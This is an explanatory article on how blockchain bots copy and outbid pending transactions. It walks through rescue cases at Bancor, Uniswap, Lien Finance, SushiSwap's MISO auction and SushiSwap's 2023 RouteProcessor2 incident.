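# Races between automated attackers and rescuers on blockchains, and what they imply for AI agents whose actions cannot be undone

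## How pending transactions can be seen, copied and overtaken

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, without a central operator. On public blockchains such as Ethereum, anyone can send a transaction, other people can often see it before it takes effect, and the parties normally cannot reverse it afterwards. Much of the money on these networks sits in smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that hold and move funds by their own rules. When someone finds a flaw in one of these programs, a race can start between thieves, bots that copy the thieves, and rescuers who try to take the money first to return it. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools. These races also offer evidence on the newer problem of how such an agent should act when its mistakes are permanent.

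### From sending to finality

Suppose a user wants to withdraw money from a smart contract on Ethereum. The user's wallet, an application that manages the account's secret key, writes and signs a transaction that names the contract and the instruction. The signature proves which account sent the transaction. A contract runs only when someone calls it and never starts a transaction itself.

The sender also offers a fee. Ethereum measures computation in units of gas, and the fee is the gas used multiplied by a price per unit. That price is the sum of a base fee, which the network destroys, and a tip, which goes to the validator that produces the block. *Transactions*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, gives an example in which sending 1 ETH (ether, the network's currency) costs 0.0042 ETH. The network destroys 0.00399 ETH of that and the validator receives 0.00021 ETH. Races depend on the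 tip, even though it is small in this example, because a sender who wants to go ahead of others raises it.

On the simplest route, the wallet broadcasts the transaction and the network's computers pass it along. Each computer keeps a copy in its mempool, the public waiting area where anyone can read a transaction before it enters a block. Blocks are batches of transactions, and Ethereum adds one about every 12 seconds. The network picks a validator, a participant that has locked up a deposit of at least 32 ETH, to propose each block, and other validators confirm it. Most validators leave assembling and ordering the transactions to a specialist, the block builder.

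Transactions within a block execute one after another, so their order can determine which ones succeed. If two try to withdraw the same 100 units, the first gets the money and the second fails. *SoK*, a survey of decentralized finance (Werner, Perez and colleagues, 2021), lists "atomicity" among the properties that financial contracts need, meaning that a transaction either succeeds completely or leaves balances and contracts as they were. A sender whose attempt fails therefore loses only a fee.

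A new block becomes harder to undo as validators vote for it. The Ethereum Foundation puts the expected time to finality at 16 minutes, with 12.8 for two rounds of voting and 3.2 for the average wait before they begin. Reversing finalized blocks would cost the attackers at least a third of all the ether validators have deposited, which Ben Edgington, in a guide to the protocol, put at almost 13 million ETH. This protection also covers thefts that follow the contract's rules, because they are valid transactions.

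### Why theft and rescue are the same act

Ethereum is permissionless, meaning anyone can use it without an identity check or approval. A contract can add its own checks, such as a rule that only the depositor may withdraw a deposit, and a flaw is often a gap in those checks. If the gap lets any caller take the funds, a thief and a rescuer send the same instruction to the same contract, and their transactions differ only in the address that receives the money.

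Even the address may tell an observer little. A rescuer, or white hat, often has to move the money into an account of their own before returning it, and for that period they hold other people's funds just as a thief would. What they do next separates the two. The network has no means of checking an intention, and it executes whichever valid transaction comes first. (A theft with a stolen key is a different matter, since only someone who holds the key can repeat it.)

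A rescuer who tries to save the money therefore also publicly shows how to take it. *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, the investment firm Paradigm's account of a failed rescue on the exchange Uniswap in 2020, compares such a transaction to a flashing "free money" sign.

Front-running means seeing a pending transaction and getting one's own executed before it. Simpler bots look for familiar patterns, such as a large trade that is about to move a price. A generalized front-runner copies any pending transaction that would be profitable for its operator, whatever its purpose. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, outlines the procedure: the bot replaces the sender's address with its own, tests the altered copy on its own machine, and submits it with a higher fee if it makes a profit. The bot can exploit a flaw it was not programmed to find because the original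 sender, whether thief or rescuer, has already worked out how.

### A small example of the bidding

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the burned base fee. A flawed contract holds 100 units. A rescuer broadcasts a transaction, with a fee of 1, that would move all 100 to safety. If nobody interferes, the owners get back 99.

A bot copies the transaction and offers 2. Whoever orders the block earns more by putting the bot's transaction first, so the bot takes the 100, pays 2 and keeps 98. The rescuer's transaction reaches an empty contract and fails. But 98 is a large profit for very little work, so a second bot would offer 3 and keep 97, and a third would offer 4.

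A bot that wins with a bid of *b* keeps 100 − *b*, less its own costs. As long as the leading bid leaves a worthwhile profit, a losing bot does better by offering slightly more, so the bidding can keep rising until it comes close to 100 minus the bots' costs. The rescuer has a reason to raise its bid too, because saving even one unit is better for the owners than saving none.

| Who wins | Winning bid | Builder and validator get | Bot keeps | Owners get back |
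|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuer, without rivals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| First bot | 2 | 2 | 98 | 0 |
| One of many bots | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Rescuer, against many bots | 91 | 91 | 0 | 9 |

In the last row, the rescuer wins the race but the owners still lose 91. Each unit added to the winning bid goes from the rescued funds to the people who make the block, and the owners get it back only if those people choose to return it. A rescuer could instead pay the fee with their own money and bear the loss themselves.

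How close bids come to the ceiling depends on how many bots notice the opportunity in time and how long they have to respond. For heavily contested trades between exchanges, *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* puts the share that goes in fees at 90% or more. A bot with no competitors has no reason to offer much.

### The auctions in "Flash Boys 2.0"

Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) published the first large study of this bidding, *Flash Boys 2.0*, when miners did the work that validators do now. Miners used computing power to compete for the right to add blocks. The study recorded pending Ethereum transactions for nine months from computers in several parts of the world. Its title alludes to Michael Lewis's book about high-speed traders on Wall Street. Front-running is often illegal in regulated markets, where it typically involves a broker who knows a client's order in advance, but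 on Ethereum everyone could see pending transactions.

The bots in the study mostly exploited price differences on decentralized exchanges, which are markets run by smart contracts. Their operators competed by resending the same transaction with ever higher fees, in contests that Daian and colleagues named priority gas auctions. In one auction, on November 15, 2018, two bots competed to fill an order to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably the result of a typing error. Filling the order could gain a bot about 0.79 ETH, then worth $267. The two bots sent 42 and 43 bids in under 14 seconds. The winning bid went out after 4.9 seconds, at more than five times the opening price, and cost its sender about $5. The loser's transaction also entered the block but failed, and its sender paid a smaller fee. Losers in these auctions therefore pay too, but only part of what they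 bid.

Both bots kept bidding for almost nine seconds after that, presumably because they had not yet received the new block. At the last price bid, a transaction that used as much gas as the winner's would have cost about 1 ETH in fees, more than the trade was worth. The winner paid only about 2% of the trade's value because the miner had included its transaction in the block before the bids rose that high.

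In the wider data, too, bidding usually took less of the winner's revenue than it could have. Across 138,948 such trades, the winning bot kept a median of 65% of the revenue, and most opportunities drew no rival. Daian and colleagues suspected that the bots were also tacitly cooperating to keep bids low, at the miners' expense. But these were mostly small, routine trades, with perhaps a few hundred dollars at stake, so the 65% is a poor guide to how bots would bid for a contract holding millions.

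The study also introduced the term "miner extractable value" (MEV) for the profit that miners could draw from contracts by controlling the order of transactions. Validators replaced miners on Ethereum in September 2022, and MEV now stands for maximal extractable value, the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), from the European Union's securities authority, ESMA, applies the term to miners, validators and other agents alike. Daian and colleagues saw a danger to the blockchain itself, because miners might find it worthwhile to rewrite recent blocks if past transactions had left enough value to take.

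### Builders and private submission

In an early essay, Flashbots, a project that set out to contain these effects, listed the adoption of generalized front-runners among the signs of a coming crisis, along with traders who were pushing up transaction fees for everyone. It responded with a private channel through which traders could send transactions with sealed bids straight to miners, bypassing the public mempool. The auctions continued, but bidders could no longer see each other's offers.

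The present arrangement, described in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), grew out of that channel. Searchers, the traders who run bots, look for profitable opportunities and send bundles of transactions to builders. A builder combines them with other transactions into a candidate block and offers a payment to the validator whose turn it is to propose a block. A relay, an intermediary that both sides trust, checks the candidates and sends the validator a summary of the highest-paying one. The validator signs without seeing the contents, and the relay releases the full block only afterwards.

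Senders pay for priority through the tip, a direct payment to the builder, or both. The builder passes part of the money to the validator and keeps the rest. In the invented example, the 91 units are split between them in this way. Zhang and colleagues report that by December 2025, more than 92.5% of Ethereum's blocks were produced through this arrangement.

One builder, Titan, produces about half of all Ethereum blocks, and the top three builders produce more than 90%, according to *Becoming Immutable* (Canidio and Pahari, 2025). The split between builders and validators still relies on software outside Ethereum's own rules. *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes an upgrade that would add this split to those rules. *Ethereum Sets 15 December for Glamsterdam on Hoodi Testnet* (Cryptured, 2026) gives a date for the test network but none yet for the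 main one.

Many transactions are now sent directly to a builder or miner, so that they are not publicly visible before they execute. This is called private submission. In *Sandwiched and Silent*, Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) found that the private share of all Ethereum transactions rose from about 32% in November 2024 to 50% in February 2025. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) looked only at swaps, which are trades of one token for another. They found that the share passing through the public mempool fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% in mid-2026, so a bot that watches only the mempool now misses most swaps.

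Some parties can still see private transactions before they are confirmed. Builders receive them in readable form, and relays see the blocks they check. Some private services also show pending transactions to searchers, who bid for the right to trade immediately afterwards, which returns some money to the user. One such service discloses the whole transaction, but only to searchers it has approved. Transactions can also be exposed by accident when a block arrives too late, because the other validators drop it but its contents are already public. Heimbach and colleagues identified 56,730 private swaps in dropped blocks between January 2024 and June 2026, of which bots later attacked 2,875.

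Heimbach and colleagues measured sandwich attacks on public and private Ethereum transactions. In these attacks, a bot trades just before and just after a victim to profit from the price movement. Over three years, they counted about 1.79 million attacks on public transactions, by 195 bots, and 30,607 on private ones, by seven bots that probably belong to a single operator. About 63% of the private transactions attacked appear in the records of at least one service that shows transactions to searchers. No builder stood out as a likely source of leaks. These figures suggest that private submission gives strong protection, though it depends on the good behavior of whoever is allowed to see the transactions. The study did not measure the copying of rescues, which is a different act from sandwiching a trade.

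Sending a transaction privately can also delay it, because a transaction that only one builder has received must wait until that builder wins. Canidio and Pahari examined 15,097 candidate blocks from about eight minutes of December 3, 2024, and found that 21% of ordinary users' transactions appeared in at least one losing candidate but not in the winning block. Twelve transactions stayed with a single losing builder for two or three rounds and then appeared in the public mempool, where a bot attacked one of them. The sample is tiny, but a rescuer's transaction that followed this path would be delayed and then exposed. Using the same data, Pahari and Canidio (2025) attribute between 77% and 84% of the fees in winning blocks to transactions that appeared in only one builder's blocks (*How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?*).

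Some blockchains handle pending transactions differently. Base and Arbitrum, two networks built on top of Ethereum, send all transactions to a single operator that sets their order. Solana has no public mempool and forwards transactions to the validators due to produce the next blocks, while Tron has a public mempool and orders transactions by time of arrival. On all of these networks, as on Ethereum, any secrecy ends when the transaction executes, because the block is public. A copycat, a person or bot that repeats an exploit after seeing it used, can then try the exploit on any money the flaw still exposes.

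## Early rescues on Ethereum: one lost to a bot, two that avoided the race

### Bancor, June 2020: a rescue in public view

In June 2020, two bots copied a rescue in progress. Bancor, a decentralized exchange on Ethereum, had introduced a new version of its trading contract on June 16. Before trading through it, users gave it an approval, which is permission to move tokens out of their wallets, with no limit on the amount. Only the contract should have been able to use that permission, but a mistake in the code let anyone use it to take tokens from those users' wallets.

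Bancor's team learned of the mistake two days later and decided to take the tokens before a thief did. *Bancor Network Hack 2020* (2020), by 1inch, another trading service, is the fullest reconstruction and is based on an analysis of the blockchain transactions. The team started at 03:06 UTC on June 18. One bot joined almost immediately and another three minutes later. For nearly four hours, the team and the bots both emptied users' wallets. The team moved $410,194 to safety and the bots took $135,229, about a quarter of the total. The first bot took nearly all of the bots' share, in 16 withdrawals.

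In a statement reported in The Block's *DEX protocol Bancor suffered security vulnerability, migrated $455K worth of user funds*, Bancor confirmed that bots had front-run the rescue and put the rescued sum somewhat higher, at $455,349. About $135,000 had gone to addresses that did not belong to Bancor, so the company was wrong to say that all user funds were safe, as Gerard (2020) pointed out the same day in *Bancor releases smart contract security hole, hacks self*.

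The bots could not distinguish a trading opportunity from a theft, so their operators may not have known what the bots were doing. 1inch found contact details for both operators and thought they might therefore agree to return the money. Bancor said it was discussing the money's return in exchange for a bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. Revoke.cash, a service that helps users cancel approvals, still lists the $135,000 as stolen.

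Bancor's team kept most of the money partly because it was spread across many wallets. Each time a bot beat the team to a withdrawal, it took only the money in that withdrawal, and the team could go on to the next wallet. If all the money had been in one place, a single copied transaction could have taken everything.

### The Uniswap tokens, August 2020: a disguise that failed

Two months later, Dan Robinson of Paradigm, which had a stake in the exchange Uniswap, faced that situation when he tried to rescue a user's tokens. The user had accidentally sent them to one of Uniswap's own contracts and asked in a support channel whether they could be recovered. The tokens represented a share in a trading pool and were worth about $12,000. Robinson first assumed they were lost, but late that night he realized that anyone could withdraw them. The contract was designed to pay out whatever pool tokens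 it held to an address the caller chose, so this was not a flaw in the usual sense. Even if nobody noticed the mistake, the next user to withdraw their own share might receive the extra money by accident.

Robinson already knew about generalized front-runners from Phil Daian, lead author on *Flash Boys 2.0*, and expected them to copy a plain withdrawal. Several engineers, including his colleague Georgios Konstantopoulos, therefore helped prepare a disguised one. They wrote their own contracts and split the withdrawal into two transactions, so that the one that collected the money would look worthless to a bot that didn't also consider the other. Both had to enter the same block, and the team hoped the block would be complete before any bot connected the two.

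The disguise also caused a problem. The team reached the network through a commercial service that screened out transactions that seemed certain to fail, and it kept rejecting the second transaction because it looked like one of these. After several failed attempts and restarts, the team became careless under the time pressure and let the second transaction go into a later block than the first. Someone else withdrew the tokens within seconds of the second transaction appearing in the mempool. The team's transaction then failed because nothing was left to withdraw.

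Robinson and Konstantopoulos took their title, *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, from a science fiction novel in which any civilization that reveals its position is destroyed. They wrote that they had known about the bots in theory but had still underestimated them. They regretted departing from their plan and thought that more preparation would probably have got both transactions into one block. They thought it would have been better still to have a miner put the transaction directly into a block before the bots could see it, but they didn't know a miner who could do this.

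It is unclear whether the disguise would have worked even if the team had carried it out perfectly. The money had been available to anyone for about eight hours, but nobody took it until the rescuers' transaction showed how to get it, and then it was gone within seconds.

### How common were the copying bots?

The bot that took the Uniswap tokens may not have been a generalized front-runner. Many bots watched Uniswap closely, and someone might have programmed one to look for exactly this kind of withdrawal. *Scientists in Action* (Manuskin, 2020) described an experiment by the wallet company ZenGo that ruled out this explanation. Manuskin created a new contract, which no bot could have seen before, and put a little ether in it as bait. The contract paid the ether to whoever supplied a secret phrase. Manuskin then sent transactions containing the phrase and watched whether anyone else used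 it first.

The first attempt went through undisturbed. The bait was only 0.035 ETH, about $20, and the transaction may have entered a block before any bot could react. Manuskin then raised the bait to 0.04 ETH and let the transaction wait about three minutes. A bot copied it and took the money, offering a gas price higher than Manuskin's by less than one part in ten million.

In the next round, Manuskin hid the withdrawal inside a call to a second contract. A different bot found it and took 0.055 ETH within seconds. This bot was much more successful than the first, and its account held about $180,000. Its operator had commented online about the Bancor rescue, so Manuskin suspected that the bot had taken part in it.

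Two more attempts, with a more elaborate disguise, succeeded, although one transaction was pending for about seven minutes. Manuskin was not sure why they had worked, and warned that more capable bots might have ignored such small sums. The experiment showed that bots could copy transactions they had never been programmed to recognize, but it included too few attempts to measure how often they did so. CoinDesk's *New Research Sheds Light on the Front-Running Bots in Ethereum’s Dark Forest* quotes Manuskin's impression that these bots were "more prominent than one might think."

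In a larger study, *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest*, Ferreira Torres, Camino and State (2021) searched Ethereum's history from its launch in July 2015 to November 2020. They found 199,725 front-running attacks, with a total profit of $18.41 million. Nearly all were sandwich attacks on traders. Only 2,983 were copying attacks, which the study calls displacement.

The median profit from copying a transaction was about $159, though the largest was $223,150. One attacker, identified by linking accounts and contracts that worked together, carried out 2,249 of the 2,983 attacks and earned more than $4.1 million, roughly 90% of the profit from copying. A rescuer in 2020 therefore had more reason to fear a few very active bots than a large number of bots.

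These figures are lower bounds. Ferreira Torres and colleagues looked for pairs of transactions in which one contained nearly all of the other's input, and counted only copies that passed through the attacker's own contract. The search could easily miss a bot that picked out a call hidden inside another transaction, as the second bot in Manuskin's experiment did. The study also did not separate rescues from other copied transactions, so it does not show how often rescues failed.

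It does show that copying cost attackers an average fee of about $14, against an average profit of $1,538. So by late 2020, rival bots had rarely bid fees up enough to give miners most of the profit, and the bots' operators kept nearly all of the money. The bots at Bancor likewise paid only 1.92 ETH in fees, a few hundred dollars, for the $135,229 they took.

### Lien Finance, September 2020: a private route through a mining pool

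Within weeks of the failure at Uniswap, other rescuers had to protect a sum about 800 times as large. In *Escaping the Dark Forest*, the pseudonymous security researcher samczsun and several other participants tell the story. One evening, samczsun came across a contract holding over 25,000 ETH, worth more than $9.6 million. It belonged to Lien Finance, a project for trading bond-like products. A flaw let anyone create the project's tokens for free and exchange them for all the ether in the contract.

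Reporting the flaw was risky because if samczsun described it to the wrong person, that person could take the money. Lien's developers were anonymous, and the people who ran its chat channel might have been only early supporters. Two security firms, ConsenSys Diligence and CertiK, had reviewed Lien's code, so samczsun looked for someone at either firm who knew the developers. Samczsun did not want to put the details in writing, so Alex Wade of ConsenSys Diligence joined a video call.

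Wade and samczsun considered two options and disliked both. If they used the flaw to take the money themselves, a bot might copy them. If Lien publicly urged its users to withdraw, attackers would also learn that there was a flaw to find, and they could act while users were still withdrawing.

They turned to Scott Bigelow, a researcher who had helped in the failed Uniswap rescue and had since built a system for deceiving front-running bots. Bigelow had tested it with only $200 and did not want to rely on it for $9.6 million. But Bigelow and another researcher, Tina Zhen, had also been trying to get miners to cooperate with rescuers. They now looked for a miner that would accept the transactions privately.

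Zhen contacted SparkPool, a mining pool (a group of miners who combine their computing power). Its co-founder, Shaoping Zhang, at first thought Zhen was asking about a "whitelist" service, because "whitelist" and "white hat" sound similar in Chinese. SparkPool was already developing a private submission feature but had never tested it. Its developers finished it in about two hours, fixed some bugs and gave Bigelow access.

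The rescuers had prepared four transactions that would create a large number of Lien's tokens and send them to Lien's developers. The developers would then exchange the tokens for the ether. One advantage was that Bigelow would never hold the money, so he would not appear to have received $9.6 million in income.

After a test with a meaningless transaction, Bigelow sent the real ones. Only SparkPool had them, and it was using only part of its computing power to process them, so the group had to wait while other miners produced blocks. After about 15 blocks, the four transactions went through in the right order. Lien's developers then withdrew most of the ether. Their withdrawal was publicly visible while it was pending, but nobody intercepted it. A bot that copied only the withdrawal would presumably have failed because it held none of the tokens. The whole operation took seven hours.

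The plan protected the money from the bots, but a smaller number of people could still have taken it. The most important were at SparkPool, where a roomful of developers was helping. The pool could have copied the rescue and kept the money without outbidding anyone. Ferreira Torres and colleagues also point out that this method depends entirely on an honest and reliable mining pool.

The rescuers also had to be sure that the anonymous people receiving the tokens were Lien's developers. They relied on the audit firms to confirm this, after checking the identities of the people at CertiK. Zhen first confirmed through personal contacts that an account on the messaging service WeChat belonged to CertiK's chief technology officer. After a further check by official email, the group admitted only one CertiK employee to the call. The rescuers told Lien's developers about the risks and asked for their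 permission before approaching any mining pool. Zhen initially told SparkPool only how much money was in danger, without naming the project.

The plan could have failed even if everyone was honest. A bug in SparkPool's new software might have broadcast the transactions to the whole network. Other miners might have replaced the block that contained them, which would have made the transactions pending again after their contents were public. The group worried about this until several more blocks had followed. At any time during the seven hours, someone else could also have found the same flaw by reading the contract's code.

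Lien's developers eventually abandoned the project, but its contracts stayed in operation and could still spend tokens from the wallets of users who had once approved them. Revoke.cash's *Lien Finance Hack* (2026) records that on July 24, 2026, an attacker took about $542,000 in this way by selling almost worthless bond tokens to Lien's trading pools. *~$39.5M Lost* (2026), by the security firm BlockSec, also lists the theft and attributes it to faulty checks in the bond exchange. This flaw was unrelated to the one found in 2020, when rescuers saved the money that was then in danger.

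### SushiSwap's auction, August 2021: ending the sale

The largest sum in these early cases was in an auction on MISO, a platform that the exchange SushiSwap ran for selling newly issued tokens. On August 16, 2021, the Dutch auction, in which the price falls over time, held more than 109,000 ETH from bidders, worth about $350 million. *Two Rights Might Make A Wrong*, by samczsun, recounts hour by hour what happened after a chance look at the auction's code.

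Two parts of the contract were safe separately but dangerous together. One let a user combine several instructions in a single transaction, and the other accepted bids in ether. When a user combined several bids, the contract counted the same payment once for each bid, so the user could bid without paying the full amount. samczsun at first thought this was the extent of the damage, then saw that the contract also refunded any bid that exceeded the auction's overall limit. An attacker could claim refunds for money they had never paid, and the contract would pay them from the other bidders' ether.

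After testing the attack on a private copy of the blockchain, samczsun asked Konstantopoulos to check the finding. Within an hour of samczsun's first look at the contract, they and Robinson were contacting Sushi's team. According to Sushi's *Postmortem (08/16/2021)* (2021), nobody could pause the contract or replace its code.

The group considered three options:

- It could do nothing and hope that no one noticed the flaw before the auction ended. This avoided drawing attention to the problem but left the whole $350 million exposed in the meantime.
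- It could use the flaw to take the money, probably hiding the transaction from bots through Flashbots' private channel. The rescuers would not have needed a mining pool to build one overnight, but they would still have depended on the channel to keep the transaction secret.
- It could buy all the tokens that were still for sale and then close the auction at once. Closing it required special permissions, and would move the ether out of the flawed contract to a secure wallet.

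After a short debate, the group chose the third option as the cleanest. The rescuers would use the auction's normal functions, so their transaction would not show how the attack worked, and a bot could not simply copy it and redirect the money to itself. Once the auction had closed, nobody could use the flaw to steal that money, though an attacker who already understood it could still have struck first.

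Buying the remaining tokens would have been expensive, so the group planned to use a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. While writing the contract, they discovered that a second MISO auction was running with the same flaw and about $8 million in bids. It had no upper limit, so they could not end it early by buying everything. For the same reason it offered no refunds, so an attacker could place false bids but could not take money out.

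Closing the first auction early might lead someone to look for the reason and find the flaw in the second. The group decided to go ahead because the $350 million, unlike the $8 million, was in immediate danger. Meanwhile, Sushi's engineers worked on protecting the second auction. They had found a setting they could change while it was running and planned to use it to reject bids not backed by real ether.

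The loan proved unnecessary because another buyer filled the auction at the last moment, as the Sushi engineer Mudit recounts in *A peek inside the MISO war room*. The team selling the tokens preferred to close the sale itself, by hand. The rescuers discussed whether a bot might notice the transaction and interfere, and judged this very unlikely. The sellers closed the auction about five hours after samczsun first looked at the code, and no bidder lost money. The second auction ended later that day without incident.

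### Secrecy, trust and removing the prize

The three teams tried to hide different things. Robinson's team sent its transactions in public and tried to hide their purpose, so its plan would work only if no bot understood them in time. The Lien rescuers hid the transactions themselves from everyone except a few people they had chosen and, where possible, checked. At MISO, the sellers could close their auction openly because an onlooker would learn little from it, so the rescuers had to hide only why they wanted it closed.

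Disguise remained in use after 2020. *Surviving in Dark Forest*, by Ma, Jiang and colleagues, later catalogued 32 strategies for evading front-running bots. Some of Manuskin's disguised transactions had also succeeded. But a rescuer who relies on disguise usually has one chance, and cannot know in advance which bots are watching or how capable they are.

The hours spent on preparation mattered less than the rescuers feared. Nobody else used the flaw at Lien or MISO while the teams were checking identities, testing software and debating their options. Robinson's team lost the tokens only after it rushed. This is weak evidence for taking time in general, because rescuers write accounts like these only when no thief has acted first. None of the teams could know how long it had. Still, the greatest danger in these cases began when a usable transaction became public, so extra time spent keeping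 it private was probably worth the risk.

Closing the auction was the safest of the approaches, but it was possible only because someone had the authority to do it, the group could reach that person within hours, and the contract had a normal function that moved the money out of danger. Lien's rescuers could empty the contract only by using its flaw, and Robinson could recover the Uniswap tokens only through a withdrawal that anyone could make.

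## SushiSwap, April 2023: a rescue attempt that bots copied

On Saturday, April 8, 2023, less than two years after its auction ended safely, SushiSwap launched a new version of its exchange. It used a contract, RouteProcessor2, that chose a route for each trade. As at Bancor, users had to approve the contract before trading, and a mistake in the code let anyone use those approvals to take tokens from their wallets. According to Sushi's *RouteProcessor2 Post Mortem* (2023), the contract was on 14 networks, nobody could pause it or replace its code, and only users could cancel their approvals.

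### The night of April 8

HYDN, a security firm, found the flaw that night and told Sushi's developers. Together they removed the new contract from SushiSwap's website so that no more users would approve it there, but the contract kept working. HYDN's chief executive, Warren Mercer, said in Blockworks' *SushiSwap Pays $200K Bounty to Recover $600K Stolen by Hackers* that they could either warn users to cancel their approvals, or take the tokens before a thief did and return them later. They chose the rescue and began to list the exposed wallets and write the contracts they would need.

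Cryptonewz's *Sushi DEX Recovers 100 Ether After Millions Lost on Weekend Exploit* (2023) reports that 190 addresses on Ethereum and just over 2,000 on Arbitrum had approved the contract by the following Monday. Most of the money at risk was in one wallet, which belonged to a fund run by 0xSifu, a well-known pseudonymous investor. Sushi's developers recognized the address and quickly contacted 0xSifu, who agreed to cancel the approval.

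Meanwhile, a security researcher known as trust__90 had found the same flaw independently. In a podcast interview with Li, he said he had previously developed exploits at NSO Group, a maker of surveillance software. He reported the flaw through Immunefi, a platform where projects offer rewards for finding bugs. Immunefi automatically closed the report because Sushi had not yet added the new contract to its reward program. Sushi's developers reopened it 20 minutes later and replied that they knew about the problem and were looking into it.

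0xSifu had still not canceled the approval when trust__90 took 100 WETH (wrapped ether, a token worth the same as ether) from the wallet, intending to return it. But trust__90 sent his transactions through the public mempool, where generalized front-runners could see and copy them. They and other copycats repeated the theft in 18 transactions. Within seconds, the wallet had lost about 1,800 WETH, worth about $3.3 million.

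The bots had to do more than put their own address into a copied transaction. trust__90's rescue consisted of three transactions, and he later said the bots had rebuilt all three and set up their own contracts. In 2020, Robinson's team had hoped that splitting a withdrawal into two transactions would confuse a bot.

BlockSec's monitoring system also detected the attack and took 100 ETH out of the wallet, and BlockSec returned the money. News of the theft then spread on Twitter, and other people began to exploit the flaw. Keeping the flaw secret no longer protected anyone, so Sushi told HYDN to start its rescue at once. HYDN emptied as many exposed wallets as it could on each network. It also set up a system to detect further attacks and get its own transactions in first.

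At 9:42 a.m. Eastern Time on Sunday, SushiSwap's head, Jared Grey, announced that a "large portion" of the affected money was secure, according to Cryptonewz's *SushiSwap Exchange Suffers Major $3.3 Million Smart Contract Hack*. But two days later, the rescued tokens that users would soon be able to claim came to only about $51,000, according to Haig's *Sushi Plans To Reimburse Victims Of $3.4M Exploit*. HYDN's total later passed $750,000. The rescue went on for weeks because some users, unaware of the problem, kept sending tokens to wallets that were still exposed.

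Sushi paid HYDN a reward of $200,000, more than a quarter of what the firm had saved by then. Sushi promised to return users' rescued tokens in full once they had canceled their approvals, so users did not bear the cost of the reward. People whose tokens had gone to thieves had to file separate claims, which Sushi reviewed case by case.

### What happened to the 1,800 ether

Sushi's post-mortem, last updated on April 26, accounts for nearly all of the money from 0xSifu's wallet. The amounts it lists total slightly less than 1,800 because the 1,800 figure is approximate.

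| Where the money was | Amount (ETH) | Returned? |
|---|---|---|
| With 0xSifu | 190 | Yes, directly |
| In an account run by Sushi's developers | about 685 | Yes, to Sushi |
| In Sushi's rescue contract | 10 | Yes, to Sushi |
| In the rewards vault of Lido, a staking service | about 796 | No |
| With one unidentified taker | 94.9 | No |

The 190 ETH returned directly to 0xSifu probably came from the two would-be rescuers. BlockSec returned its 100 ETH. Blockworks' *SushiSwap Smart Contract Bug Leads to $3.3M Hack* reports that 90 of another 100 ETH had come back, and that trust__90 would give his 10 ETH bounty to a recovery fund. The operator of a bot known as c0ffeebabe.eth was among those who repaid Sushi, returning more than 300 ETH.

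The largest part of the loss went to fees the bots paid while competing to get their copies executed first. The prize was large enough that they bid far more than bots had at Bancor. According to BlockSec's same-day analysis, reported in ForkLog's *BlockSec recovers 100 ETH stolen from SushiSwap hacker* (2023), about 44.5% of the lost money went to block builders. Some bots gave up more than 80% of what they took. c0ffeebabe.eth's bot paid 678 ETH to a single builder, beaverbuild, in one transaction.

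Most of these fees ended up with Lido, which pools ether from many people and uses it to run validators. In a request on Lido's forum, Sushi traced 795.98 ETH to the vault through five transactions. The transactions were in two blocks three apart, so the payments arrived within about 36 seconds of each other. Lido's software then automatically sent about 39.8 ETH to Lido's treasury and the same amount to the companies that operate its validators. The other 716 ETH was mixed with ordinary rewards and deposited for Lido's users across 33 validators.

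The people who took money from the wallet could be contacted and asked to return it, and most of them did. But the fees had quickly spread among thousands of people who had done nothing wrong and didn't know they had received them. Besides deciding who got the money, competition between the bots made much of it harder to recover.

### Lido's 40 ether

Nobody seriously tried to take back what Lido had passed on to its users, so the argument was mainly about the 39.8 ETH in its treasury, worth about $72,000. Hasu, a pseudonymous adviser to Lido, argued against refunding a bot's victim because every trader who had lost money to a sandwich attack could then ask for the same, and Lido would have to judge which Ethereum transactions were legitimate. Hasu later compared Lido to a subway that a bank robber uses to escape, where the fare pays for a service and is not owed to the bank.

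Supporters of a refund replied that the source of this money was not in doubt. To limit the number of claims, one suggested that Lido consider only known exploits that had brought it more than 50 ETH. The proposal that went to a vote, *A decision on an outflow of ≈40 ETH from the Lido DAO* (2023), did not address the general question and covered only whether Lido should send the 39.8 ETH to 0xSifu as a gesture of goodwill.

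About two-thirds of the votes cast were in favor, but turnout fell short of the 50-million-vote threshold reported in CoinDesk's *Tensions Rise Between SushiSwap, Lido Over Return of Exploited Funds* (2023). Grey publicly said that not returning the money was theft. A second vote in late May drew even fewer voters, nearly all of them against. It also failed for lack of turnout, and Lido kept the money.

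By then, someone arguing Sushi's case on the forum said that all the other recipients had returned what they owed. If so, a little over 1,000 of the 1,800 ETH came back. Sushi had promised to repay all users in full, including whatever thieves kept, but it was still trying to recover 0xSifu's money in May, which suggests it had not yet paid the full amount. It is unclear whether 0xSifu ever received the rest.

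### The dispute over trust__90

Matthew Lilley, SushiSwap's chief technology officer, said that trust__90 had made the theft worse by sending a public transaction while the team was still working on the problem, "causing absolute havoc." BlockSec's *#8* (2024), part of a series on the ten leading security incidents of 2023, argues that trust__90 should have used a private route and should not have tried to rescue only 100 ETH when far more was at risk. Both criticisms are sound, although BlockSec has a commercial interest, since the same article advertises its system for blocking attacks.

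Rescuing only part of the balance may have mattered more than using the public mempool, although the mempool got most of the attention. Sending the same transactions privately would have hidden them only until they entered a block. About 1,700 WETH would still have been in the wallet, and copycats could have taken it in the next block or two. A private rescue of the whole balance would have left nothing in that wallet for them to take, though it would still have shown them how to rob other wallets.

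trust__90 did not claim that the rescue had been a good idea. Someone asked him why he had not simply warned 0xSifu. In his reply, quoted in crypto.news' *Here’s how MEV bots on SushiSwap caused a $3.3m loss*, he said he hadn't known how advanced the bots were. He had believed that "every second matters" and had wanted to rescue tokens from more wallets. He also pointed out that he could have made far more money from the flaw if that had been his aim. This is plausible, because he had reported the flaw before using it and returned what he took.

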